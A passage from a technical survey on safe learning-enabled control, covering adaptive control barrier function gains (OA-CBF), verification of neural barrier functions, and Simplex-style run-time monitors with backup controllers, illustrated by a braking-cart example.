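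The networks learn these numbers from simulated runs with random surroundings and gains. Runs that end in a collision or without a feasible input get a large penalty as their risk. During operation, each network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the risk, and OA-CBF applies two tests to these values.

The first test rejects a gain if the three networks' predictions disagree too much, which suggests that the situation is unlike their training data. To set the threshold, Kim and colleagues recorded the greatest disagreement in each of 200,000 simulated runs per system and chose a value that 95 percent of the runs stayed below. The second test accounts for randomness in the outcome itself. For each network, it averages the worst 5 percent of predicted outcomes, which for a normal distribution gives the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations, and it rejects the gain if any of these averages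 exceeds λ₁. Among the gains that pass both tests, the algorithm applies the one with the best predicted progress.

### What the checks cover

The other tests depend on the test for the certified set. When the cart's gain switched from 2.5 to 1, the barrier inequality held exactly until the impact, so b was zero throughout and the basic risk was λ₁, just within the limit. A check of the inequality alone would have accepted the switch. The collision penalty in the training data can also lead the networks to reject such a gain, if they have learned it well.

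The 2024 version of the algorithm tested the certified set explicitly only when it chose the first gain. An example in that paper shows the danger, apparently unintentionally. A cart that moves in discrete steps is one unit from a wall and approaching it at two units per step. Kim and colleagues classify a gain of 0.1 as locally valid there because some allowed input satisfies the inequality. But the input affects only the velocity, so at the next step the cart will be one unit past the wall whatever the input is. This state lies outside the certified set, so their own definition of local validity excludes it, but they don't check that condition in the example.

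The earlier version also divided the risk by a term that grows with distance, so a distant obstacle could hide a violated condition. The later version corrects the formula and tests the certified set for every candidate.

For the disagreement test, Kim and colleagues prove that a new run from the same distribution as the calibration runs stays below the threshold with a probability of at least 95 percent. This limits how often the test rejects familiar situations, but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones, which matters more for safety. Three networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. The second test assumes that the predicted distributions are correct. It allows each accepted gain up to a 5 percent chance of exceeding the risk limit, and a controller that updates every 0.05 s makes 200 such decisions in ten seconds.

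### How OA-CBF performed

Kim and colleagues compared the methods in simulation on a wheeled robot, a drone moving in a vertical plane, a linearized model of a full drone, and a car among moving obstacles. The table gives the share of 100 trials that ended in a collision or without a feasible input, followed by the average time to reach the goal in successful trials.

| Method | Wheeled robot | Planar drone | Full drone | Car, moving obstacles |
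|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low gain | 0%, 31.1 s | 1%, 29.2 s | 0%, 24.6 s | 0%, 19.9 s |
| Fixed high gain | 39%, 10.3 s | 4%, 11.6 s | 21%, 12.5 s | 84%, 4.2 s |
| Optimal decay, one-step program | 39%, 32.3 s | 9%, none arrived | not tested | 21%, 5.2 s |
| Optimal decay, predictive planner | 0%, 29.2 s | 4%, 28.6 s | 0%, 22.7 s | not tested |
| BarrierNet | 60%, 8.1 s | 29%, none arrived | not tested | 75%, 4.0 s |
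| OA-CBF, nearest obstacle only | 11%, 23.9 s | 11%, 16.2 s | 2%, 17.0 s | 2%, 8.6 s |
| OA-CBF, all observed obstacles | 0%, 10.8 s | 0%, 16.8 s | 0%, 15.1 s | 1%, 9.8 s |

The main benefit of OA-CBF is speed. A fixed low gain was about as safe in these tests, but it took nearly three times as long on the wheeled robot, and 15 percent of the cars using it did not reach the goal in time. The very short times for BarrierNet and the high gain exclude their many failed trials.

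On the wheeled robot and the planar drone, OA-CBF set the gains of a predictive planner while BarrierNet used a one-step program, so comparing them does not separate the effect of planning ahead from the effect of how the gain is chosen. With optimal decay, the wheeled robot failed in 39 percent of trials using a one-step program and in none using a planner, so planning ahead can matter as much as how the gain is chosen. The car is a fairer test because OA-CBF also used a one-step program. On the car, OA-CBF failed once in 100 trials, compared with 21 failures for optimal decay and 75 for BarrierNet.

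The two versions of OA-CBF differ only in whether the networks consider all observed obstacles or just the nearest one. Considering all of them reduced failures on the wheeled robot from 11 percent to none. In the 2024 tests, the method also considered only one obstacle at a time, but had no collisions in 108 trials in each of two environments. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the later tests were different and also counted infeasible programs as failures, but a method that has no collisions in two environments may still fail in a third.

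In another simulation, an aircraft with both wings and lifting rotors had to slow down from 20 m/s, pass an obstacle and land. OA-CBF kept the gains low while the aircraft was fast and raised them as it slowed. The aircraft landed after about 10 s, compared with 13.5 s with a fixed low gain, and it crashed with a fixed high gain. For the cart, raising the gain is also the safe direction, and slowing down allows a higher gain.

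### Will there be a valid gain at the next update?

At each update, Kim and colleagues' OA-CBF algorithm searches for a gain that keeps the system in its certified set for the next T seconds. It updates again before those T seconds are over, so the check covers the whole time the gain is in use. The system stays safe if every update finds such a gain.

The safety guarantee depends mostly on the condition in the last sentence. Passing one check does not ensure that any gain will pass the next, and the published algorithm has no step for when none does.

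The cart can run into this problem even if every prediction is perfect. Suppose it is 3 m from the wall at 5 m/s, the nominal controller doesn't brake, and a tuner can choose any gain from 1 to 10. The tuner checks each gain over 0.2 s and updates every 0.1 s. With γ = 10, the condition requires no braking until the cart is 1 m from the wall, so this gain passes and allows the fastest progress. It passes again at 2.5 m and at 2 m. At 1.5 m, no gain between 1 and 10 passes, and full braking would only slow the cart to 3.2 m/s before it hit the wall. The cart needed 2.5 m to stop, so it was already too close well before the check first failed.

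A check with a longer horizon, covering the whole stop, rejects γ = 10 at 3 m because that gain would later require more than 5 m/s² of braking. But every other constant gain also fails from there, even though full braking would stop the cart with half a metre to spare. The tuner would have needed to choose a lower gain further away, because once the cart is at 3 m, only a different control law can stop it in time.

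Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by training on simulated runs that are long enough for the robot to reach its goal where possible. Once the robot is in a region around the goal, a stabilizing controller can keep it safe. If a prediction for such a run is correct and the surroundings don't change, the robot could keep the accepted gain until it arrives. This resembles the final safe set of a predictive filter, but a predictive filter can fall back on an explicit plan, while OA-CBF relies on a network's estimate that a good run exists. OA-CBF's next batch of candidates might not include the old gain, and a newly detected obstacle can invalidate a gain that was safe a moment earlier.

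## Proving a learned barrier function or tuner correct before use

OA-CBF relies on networks whose predictions can be wrong. If a learned component stays fixed during operation, an engineer can instead try to prove it correct beforehand. Most research on such proofs concerns neural barrier functions, networks that map the state to h.

### What the proof must show

A trained network is only a candidate barrier function. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, write out what makes it valid:

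- h is negative at every unsafe state, so the region h ≥ 0 contains only safe states.
- At every state with h ≥ 0, some allowed input satisfies the barrier condition L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −γh.

For the cart, two neurons are enough. Let w = −v be its speed towards the wall, and let ReLU(y) be the larger of y and 0, a common building block of neural networks. Take

h = p − a·ReLU(w) − 0.3·ReLU(w − 1.5)

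where learning sets the weight a. If a is not negative, h is never larger than p, so it is negative everywhere behind the wall. Under full braking, h changes at the rate −w + 5a at approach speeds up to 1.5 m/s, and at −w + 5(a + 0.3) above that. Neither rate may be negative at the edge, where h = 0. With a separate rule that keeps the speed below 3 m/s, both requirements come to a ≥ 0.3. At a = 0.3, the cart needs 1.35 m of clearance at 3 m/s, compared with 1.8 m for the largest valid constant gain.

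Training doesn't establish either property. Vertovec and colleagues train their networks with a loss that penalizes violations of both, averaged over sampled states, but a low average doesn't rule out violations between the samples. With a = 0.29 and γ = 20, for example, the barrier condition fails just below 1.5 m/s and just below 3 m/s, close to the edge. Among states drawn uniformly at random from 2 m of track and speeds up to 3 m/s in both directions, about one in 96,000 fails. A training set of 10,000 such states has a 90 percent chance of containing none that fail.

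### Polynomials, grids and solvers

Sum-of-squares programming proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y². A computer can search for such a sum efficiently. But the method generally requires the plant and h to be polynomials, and the engineer has to choose suitable terms for h. Vertovec and colleagues mention Darboux, a plant with two state variables for which researchers have reported that the method cannot find a barrier function of degree below six.

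Grid-based reachability, described earlier as a safety filter, needs no candidate, but it is generally practical only up to about five state variables.

Solvers for nonlinear arithmetic check the network itself by searching for a state that violates one of the requirements. If they prove that there is none, the network is valid. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) matches the solver to the plant. For polynomial plants, a solver such as Z3 can either prove the network valid or find a real violation. For plants with sines or exponentials, the paper uses dReal, which allows a small numerical error δ. If dReal finds no violation, the proof holds, but a reported violation may exist only within the error δ. The cart's network with a = 0.3 could cause such a false alarm, because full braking only just satisfies the condition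 at 1.5 m/s. A slightly larger weight, such as 0.31, would leave a margin.

These solvers also slow down quickly as networks grow.

### Exact checks for ReLU networks

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, each with a fixed set of active neurons, and is linear within each region. The edge of the cart's safe set crosses three regions, in which the cart is moving away from the wall, approaching it at up to 1.5 m/s, or approaching it faster. An exact method checks each region that the edge crosses. A network with two layers of 64 neurons has 2¹²⁸ conceivable combinations of active neurons, though far fewer occur.

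*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) must also check the places where regions meet. If n regions share a point, it may have to check up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) reduces this work by training the network to have fewer regions along the edge.

Ren and colleagues prove that the regions can be checked one at a time. The safe set is invariant exactly when, in every region the edge properly crosses, the plant's motion at the edge never lowers the value of that region's linear formula. Their algorithm finds one of these crossed regions and then moves from neighbor to neighbor along the edge, which finds them all if the edge is connected. They consider plants without a free input, so an engineer would first have to fix the controller, for example to full braking.

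The new method verified 17 of 24 trained networks, tested on four plants with two to six state variables, and proved the other seven invalid. This suggests that trained networks that look finished are often wrong. The 2023 method verified five of the networks and gave no answer or ran out of memory on the rest. The new method still slows down sharply as networks grow. On the plant with six variables, going from two layers of eight neurons to two layers of twelve made the check about 90 times slower.

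Ren and colleagues also criticize methods, including the one in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (2024), that assign ReLU a derivative at its corner, where it has none. In the cart example, the corner makes the required braking jump from 2.5 to 5 m/s² as the cart slows through 1.5 m/s along the edge, so a filter that uses this network isn't continuous. Smooth activation functions such as tanh avoid the problem.

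### Bound propagation on two neurons

Linear bound propagation avoids listing the regions. It takes a whole block of states at once and encloses each neuron between two straight lines.

Take the cart's network with a = 0.3 and all approach speeds from 1 to 2 m/s. The neuron ReLU(w) is active throughout and equals w. The input y = w − 1.5 of the other neuron runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so that neuron may be active or inactive. On this interval,

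0 ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ ½·(y + ½)

and inserting both lines into the network gives

p − 0.45w + 0.15 ≤ h ≤ p − 0.3w

The barrier condition also depends on the slope of h. The uncertain neuron has a slope between 0 and 1, so h falls by between 0.3 and 0.6 for each 1 m/s increase in approach speed. Under full braking, the rate of change of h is at least −w + 5·0.3, which is −0.5 at 2 m/s. The true rate is never negative here, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

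Splitting the block at 1.5 m/s solves this. Between 1 and 1.5 m/s the neuron is inactive, and the rate is −w + 1.5, which is at least 0. Between 1.5 and 2 m/s it is active, and the rate is −w + 3, which is at least 1. Both halves pass, so the proof covers the whole block.

The same bounds can also disprove a candidate. With a = 0.25, even the upper bound on the rate is −0.125 for speeds between 1.375 and 1.5 m/s, so every state at the edge with a speed in that range is a counterexample.

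In a larger network, the slope is a product of one matrix per layer, and each matrix has its own bounds. If x ≥ x₀ and y ≥ y₀, then (x − x₀)(y − y₀) ≥ 0, and so

xy ≥ x₀·y + x·y₀ − x₀·y₀

Vertovec and colleagues use McCormick relaxations, which replace a product with linear bounds, for products within the network and for the product of the network's slope and the plant's equations. They replace the plant's equations with a linear approximation plus a bound on its error. If the bounds don't settle whether the condition holds in a block of states, they split the block along its longest edge and try again. A graphics card can process many blocks in parallel. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a general tool that also works by bounding and splitting.

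### How far bound propagation scales

Vertovec and colleagues compared their method with dReal on identical tanh networks.

| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons per layer | Bound propagation | Blocks examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4, a drone near an obstacle | 3 | 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
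| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | no comparison |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | no comparison |

The method was hundreds of times faster than dReal in the cases where both finished. Part of the speedup may come from running on a graphics card, which dReal doesn't use.

Larger networks increase the time needed per block, and extra state variables increase the number of blocks. The Darboux network took about 16 milliseconds per block, while the much smaller cart-pole network took less than one. But the cart-pole has four state variables and needed over 300 times as many blocks. The method could therefore be impractical for a plant with six or more state variables, even with a small network.

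Only 2D-Control and Cart-Pole have a control input. In the other four benchmarks, the proof shows that the plant stays safe on its own.

The cart-pole proof covers pole angles up to 30 degrees, but the safety limit applies only to the cart's position. The stated conditions don't require h to be negative at the edge of the angle range, so they don't rule out the pole tipping past 30 degrees while h is still positive, and the proof doesn't apply there. The two-neuron network has the same gap at 3 m/s, which is why it needs the separate speed rule.

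### Retraining on counterexamples

When a check fails, the violating state is useful training data. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a learner fits the network and a verifier either certifies it or returns counterexamples. If there are counterexamples, the learner trains again with those states included.

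Suppose training first fits the cart's network to the braking distances at 1.5 and 3 m/s, which gives a = 0.15. The verifier returns a state at the edge with an approach speed of 1 m/s, where h falls at 0.25 m/s even under full braking. The learner raises a to 0.2, which is just enough for full braking to keep h from falling in that state. The next counterexample is at 1.5 m/s, so the learner raises a to 0.3, and the verifier then finds no more counterexamples.

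In a large network, correcting a violation at one state can create another elsewhere, so the loop of checking and correcting may never finish. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) build bound propagation and splitting into training. On a nonlinear plant, they report a larger safe set than earlier neural barrier functions achieved.

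### Checking a network that sets the gain

Bound propagation can also check a learned tuner. Suppose a network computes the cart's barrier gain γ from the distance p, and its output always lies between 1 and 1.5. Every constant gain in that range is valid up to 3 m/s. But a varying gain changes the required braking, which at the edge of the certified set becomes

|v|·(γ + p·γ′)

where γ′ is the slope of γ with respect to p. If the network raises γ from 1 to 1.5 between 2 m and 2.2 m from the wall, the slope is 2.5 per metre. At 2.1 m the formula then gives 17 m/s², far more than the motor can deliver. The proof therefore has to bound the network's slope as well as its output.

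### Deterministic guarantees from sampled motion

All these checks need the plant's equations. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) instead uses recorded steps, each containing a state, an input and the next state.

They connect the sampled states into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and make the barrier function linear on each one. An optimizer chooses its values at the corners. To cover the states in between, every corner must satisfy the barrier condition with the extra margin

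b·L·c

where b bounds the slope of the barrier function, L bounds how fast the next state changes with the current state and input, and c is the triangle's diameter. Without training and checking a network separately, the optimizer enforces the condition directly, and the result is equivalent to a ReLU network.

The margin can be large. It is about 17 cm per step for the two-neuron network with a = 0.3, steps of 0.1 s and samples every 10 cm and 0.1 m/s. Sampling ten times more finely in both position and velocity reduces it to 1.7 cm but needs a hundred times as many samples. The method can concentrate samples where the condition is hardest to satisfy, but it can only certify a set if the plant can move from the set's edge back into its interior. It cannot certify the cart's largest safe set, p ≥ v²/10, because full braking at the edge only keeps the cart on the edge.

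Strong and colleagues demonstrated the method on plants with two state variables. In the example with an input, the safe set was close to the largest possible. They say that building the triangulation becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, although newer methods reach 17. They also assume that L is known and point to methods that estimate it from data, but an estimate that is too low would invalidate the guarantee, as in safe Bayesian optimization.

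### One set of weights and one plant model

A completed proof covers the weights and the plant model that the verifier examined. The cart's network with a = 0.3 is valid for a braking limit of 5 m/s², but on the wet track, where the limit is 4 m/s², a must be at least 0.45. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps such quantities as symbols in the proof, so an engineer can insert measured values later. With a braking limit of B, the condition for the cart is

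a ≥ 1.5/B and a ≥ 3/B − 0.3

This makes it easy to recheck the network after a new measurement, as long as the measurement is right.

If learning continues after the proof, the simplest option is to freeze the barrier function. The tuner can still change the nominal controller, as with any fixed filter. In continuous time, it can also raise γ without a new proof, since γh is never negative inside the safe set. The high-order condition is different because γ also determines the safe set.

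A verifier can also check a whole range of weights at once by treating each weight as an interval. For the cart, the lower end of the interval is the hardest case, so a single check at a = 0.3 proves the result for every a from 0.3 to 0.5. Larger networks need narrow intervals. In the cart-pole network, which has 4,545 weights and biases, letting every weight into a second-layer neuron change by 0.01 can shift that neuron's input by as much as 0.64, which may make the bound too loose to prove anything.

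Once a box of parameter values is proved safe, a tuner can keep learning by projecting each update back into the box. If the lower limit for a is 0.3, a proposal of a = 0.25 would become 0.3. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin, 2025) searches for the largest connected region of parameters it can certify and projects updates onto that region. The certificate then holds regardless of the data or algorithm that produced the update. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning by clipping each parameter of a policy to its certified range. Its guarantee covers only the task for which the region was computed, so a change in the plant would require a new region.

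Projection keeps every network valid. But as with barrier gains, switching between valid networks can still cause a crash if the current state is outside the new certified set. At 3 m/s, for example, raising a from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the required clearance from 1.35 m to 1.95 m. So before it switches, the tuner must also check that the new h is not negative at the current state.

The remaining option is to verify again after each update. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) speeds this up by starting from the way the previous proof split the problem. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) verifies an interval of weights around the current ones and recomputes it only when an update falls outside it. But reusing earlier work doesn't always help. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) notes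 that in related areas of computing, a general update can force a program to redo much of its work. A full check of the cart-pole network takes 36 minutes, so it can be done between runs but not during one. The old network has to stay in use until the new one passes, and the switch needs the same check of the current state.

For most machines, it is probably best to freeze the barrier function h and tune the nominal controller, because this needs only one proof. Projection makes sense if h needs small corrections during operation, and verifying h again makes sense if the corrections are large but rare.

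### Conformal calibration

When a network is too large to verify, conformal calibration can give a statistical guarantee. An engineer sets aside states that training didn't use and computes how far each one falls short of the barrier condition. With 99 such states, sorted from smallest shortfall to largest, a new state from the same source has at least a 95 percent chance of falling short by no more than the 95th value. If that value is zero or less, the network passes at the 95 percent level. This method needs no bounds on the network's inner workings. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) uses it for barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations and tests it on point-mass and wheeled-robot models.

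*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) calibrates a network that approximates the reachability value V. The method estimates an error bound δ and subtracts it from the network's output. If a state still counts as safe after the subtraction, the probability that it is actually unsafe is below a chosen ε. δ can change with the barrier gain, so a tuner that changes the gain may need a new δ. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the function's slope. On the cart with a = 0.29, the subtraction would move the edge of the safe set away from the wall, but the motor still couldn't satisfy the barrier condition at the new edge.

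The guarantee also assumes that the states in operation resemble the calibration states. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) states its result for a test input drawn from a specified distribution. A safety filter can easily violate this assumption because it lets the nominal controller push the system to the edge of the safe set, where evenly drawn samples are rare. With a = 0.29 and γ = 20, a calibration set of 99 evenly drawn states would almost certainly contain no violation. Yet if the cart approaches from far away at 3 m/s and the nominal controller doesn't brake, the cart passes through failing states on every run, just before it has slowed to 1.45 m/s.

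An engineer can reduce this mismatch by taking the calibration states from recorded runs. But each time a tuner changes the nominal controller, it also changes which states the machine visits, so the old recordings may no longer be representative. Kim and colleagues' calibrated test for unfamiliar situations in OA-CBF also depends on the calibration data being representative of the states the machine visits in use.

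## Monitors and backup controllers during operation

A proof made before operation holds only under the conditions it assumes, and a tuner that keeps changing the nominal controller can take the machine outside those conditions. Many machines therefore also have a monitor, which checks the situation at every step and switches to a simple, trusted backup controller when safety is at risk. Engineers call this run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) also includes filters under this term, but these correct the input continuously, while a monitor with a backup switches completely from one controller to the other.

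### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. The system runs the fast program, allows it only to rearrange the list, and then checks that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

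A motor command is harder to check than a sorted list because often nobody knows the right command. Sha proposes running a doubtful command as long as the backup could still recover from the resulting state. Let R be the set of recoverable states, meaning states within the limits from which the backup keeps the system in R. In Hobbs and colleagues' version, the monitor predicts the next state under the proposed command. If that state is in R, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise the backup acts and, by the definition of R, keeps the next state in R, so a system that starts in R never leaves it.

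This argument doesn't depend on the tuned controller, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, nobody has to repeat the verification when the controller changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller may output any command, but the monitor determines whether that command reaches the machine.

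The guarantee holds only if the monitor acts while the state is still in R, the real backup controller works from every state in R, and the switch takes effect in time. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part.

The backup also limits what the better controller may do. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle. For the pendulum mentioned earlier, Wabersich and colleagues built a switching filter around a simple backup with a proven safe set. From their numbers, that set covers only about 17 percent of the angles and speeds within the limits. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*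 (2026) likewise concludes that the description of the recoverable region is what constrains a safe switching rule.

### How early the monitor must act

For the cart, the backup is full braking and R contains the approaching states with p ≥ v²/10. At 3 m/s, the cart needs 0.9 m to stop. If the monitor checks only every 0.1 s and the tuned controller may do anything in between, the cart could at worst accelerate towards the wall at 5 m/s² until the next check. It would then travel 0.325 m, reach 3.5 m/s and need another 1.225 m to stop. The monitor must therefore intervene if the cart is moving at 3 m/s and is less than 1.55 m from the wall at a check.

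*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique, in which the designer shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. The margin can be smaller if the monitor receives the proposed command and the motor holds that command until the next check. The cart then needs 1.2 m if commanded to coast and 0.9 m if commanded to brake fully.

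The margin covers only one interval without a check. If the monitor skips a check, the cart can accelerate for 0.2 s. That takes it from 1.55 m away to 0.85 m away and brings it to 4 m/s, at which speed it needs 1.6 m to stop. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the safety controller run in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either one voids it. Sha and his collaborators proposed building the simple part directly into a programmable chip, where operating-system faults can't affect it.

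### Backups that nobody has proved safe

The backup controller doesn't always have to be proven safe in advance. The monitor can simulate the backup at every check and approve the tuned controller's next step only if the backup has a safe plan from the resulting state. The monitor then stores that plan as a fallback, as a predictive filter does.

Suppose the cart is 1.3 m from the wall at 3 m/s and the tuned controller commands it to coast for 0.1 s. That would leave it 1 m away, and full braking from there would stop it 10 cm short of the wall. The monitor approves the step and stores the braking plan. At the next check the tuned controller commands coasting again, but that would leave the cart 0.7 m away, where no plan could stop it in time, so the cart follows the stored braking plan.

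*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves this kind of design safe without using any internal information about either controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally output unsafe commands, but the run-time checks provably prevent collisions. This approach is useful for learned controllers that work well but are too complex to verify beforehand.

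The simulation has to match the machine, though. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the backup's path gets longer. As a compromise, they suggest that engineers compute a moderately large safe set in advance, so that the monitor only has to find a short path into it.

### What a monitor can watch

The monitors above check how close the state is to the edge of the recoverable set. When other vehicles move too, a precomputed set may not exist. The monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) instead computes the set of states that a vehicle could reach. If this set meets an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set, a safety controller takes over. An overlap shows that a collision is possible, but showing that the safety controller can still prevent it requires a separate argument.

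A distance monitor also fails to notice when its own model is wrong. On the wet track, where the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, the cart could pass a check at 1.55 m and still hit the wall at about 1.6 m/s. Another type of monitor therefore compares the measured motion with the model. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives this comparison from the model used in the safety proof. For a cart that holds the command u for T seconds, it amounts to checking that

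v_new = v + uT and p_new = p + vT + ½uT²

hold within the tolerances that the proof allows. As long as every observed step passes, the proof applies to the real cart. When a step fails, the backup takes over.

The backup's guarantee usually depends on the same model, however. On the wet track, a coasting cart matches the model perfectly, and the mismatch appears only when the cart brakes. If it first brakes 0.9 m from the wall, the alarm comes too late, because the cart needs 1.125 m to stop. Testing the brakes far from the wall helps, as does designing the backup for weak brakes from the start, which raises the switching distance from 1.55 to 1.86 m.

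Monitors can also check for inputs unlike a learned component's training data, as the disagreement test in OA-CBF, described earlier, does. Such a monitor can warn earlier than one that checks the cart's distance to the wall, because the predictions may become unreliable while the cart is still far away. But it measures familiarity, which is only indirectly related to safety, so it can miss a network's errors in familiar states and raise alarms in unfamiliar states that are harmless.

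### When the safety filter finds no allowed input

A safety filter can also trigger the backup when its optimization program has no solution. Suppose the barrier gain is 5 and the cart approaches the wall from far away at 3 m/s, with a tuned controller that never brakes. The filter starts to brake 1.2 m from the wall. About 0.12 s later, the barrier condition requires braking of more than 5 m/s², so no allowed input satisfies it. The cart is then 0.85 m from the wall and moving at 2.6 m/s, so full braking can still stop it within 0.68 m.

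The outcome depends on how the software responds when the solver fails. If it brakes fully, the cart stops 16 cm from the wall. If it passes on the tuned controller's command, the cart hits the wall at 2.6 m/s a third of a second later. Even a correct fallback can come too late: if the motor idles for 0.1 s before the backup takes over, the cart has 0.58 m left and hits the wall at about 1 m/s.

With a gain of 10, the backup controller couldn't prevent a collision, because the filter wouldn't start braking until the cart was 0.6 m from the wall, and by then the cart would need 0.9 m to stop. A solver failure should always trigger the backup controller. But most collisions in Kim's tests with a gain of 5 happened without a solver failure, so the system also needs a monitor that directly compares the distance to the wall with the braking distance.

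### False alarms and missed alarms

A missed alarm lets the machine leave the recoverable set, while a false alarm interrupts a controller that was operating safely. Suppose the cart is 1.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s, with k_p = 1 and k_d = 2. The tuned controller already commands exactly 5 m/s² of braking. A monitor with the fixed threshold of 1.55 m still takes over, but one that checks the proposed command leaves the tuned controller in charge.

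Sensor errors make the trade-off harder. If readings can be off by 5 cm and 0.1 m/s, as in the earlier example, the fixed threshold has to rise to about 1.68 m to rule out missed alarms, and more harmless approaches will then trigger it. A model monitor is affected too, because it compares two speed readings and must tolerate a discrepancy of 0.2 m/s to avoid false alarms. On the wet track, it could then take up to 0.4 s of full braking to detect the weak brakes.

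A learned monitor's rate of false alarms may be known even when its rate of missed alarms is not. In OA-CBF, for example, about one in 20 runs in familiar situations would have a false alarm if every failed disagreement test led to a switch, but the rate of missed alarms in unfamiliar situations is unknown.

Hobbs and colleagues note that the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed detections depend on the machine. An elevator door that reopens for no reason is a nuisance, but failing to detect a person in the doorway is serious. In a fighter aircraft, an unnecessary maneuver can ruin a mission. False alarms also reduce safety indirectly, because people turn off a monitor that annoys them.

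### Switching back and forth

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. Hobbs and colleagues call a design unlatched if it returns control as soon as the alarm condition clears, and latched if the backup controller stays active until a separate release condition holds.

Suppose the cart is 1.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s, and a badly tuned controller keeps commanding full acceleration towards the wall. The monitor brakes for 0.1 s, which brings the cart to 1.225 m at 2.5 m/s. At this speed, 1.175 m is enough, so an unlatched monitor releases the cart. The tuned controller accelerates again, and at the next check the cart is back at 3 m/s with 0.95 m left, 5 cm more than it needs to stop. The cart is still safe, but the motor has gone from full braking to full acceleration and back within a fraction of a second. The pendulum filter of Wabersich and colleagues, which applied its backup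 for only 0.01 s at a time, produced this kind of chatter.

A latched monitor would keep braking until the cart stopped, 60 cm from the wall. A less drastic option is to require extra clearance before the monitor returns control. A system could also blend the two commands near the edge, although the original proof covers only the backup command alone there.

The release condition can be unsafe by itself. If the backup returns control as soon as the filter has a solution again after a solver failure, the filter may ease off the brakes too soon. The cart with γ = 2 in an earlier example hit the wall this way. It would not have collided if the backup had kept control until the cart stopped.

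### Returning control to a tuner that kept learning

If the tuner keeps learning during an intervention, the tuned controller may have changed by the time it regains control. With a fixed, valid monitor, this change can't cause a collision, because the Simplex argument holds for any tuned controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explicitly permits an adaptive high-performance controller for the same reason. But the tuner can adjust the parameters wrongly if it learns from motion that the backup controller caused.

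Suppose the tuned controller proposes to let a cart coast toward a wall while the backup brakes at 5 m/s². If the tuner records this proposal with the measured motion, the cart will appear to slow down by itself near the wall. The tuner may then reduce the damping further and trigger the next intervention sooner. It should therefore learn from the command that the motor received, or pause while the backup is in control.

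An ordinary controller's memory causes a similar problem. Suppose the backup has stopped the cart 65 cm from the wall, 15 cm short of its parking spot, and holds it there for ten seconds until an operator releases it. A PID controller that keeps integrating the error during the stop will have accumulated 1.5 metre-seconds. With an integral gain of 1, its integral term commands 1.5 m/s² towards the wall on release, ten times as much as its proportional term with k_p = 1. Resetting the integral before the PID controller takes over again avoids this jolt.

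If the tuner changes something the monitor relies on, such as the model's braking limit or the backup controller's own gains, the new values need the same checks as an updated barrier function before they take effect.

It also makes sense to limit how often control can return to the tuned controller after the backup has taken over. If every return triggers the backup again, the tuner is evidently not improving, and each intervention again depends on the brakes, sensors and timing all working. Once the limit is reached, the system could stop learning and restore the last gains that ran without an alarm.

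### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

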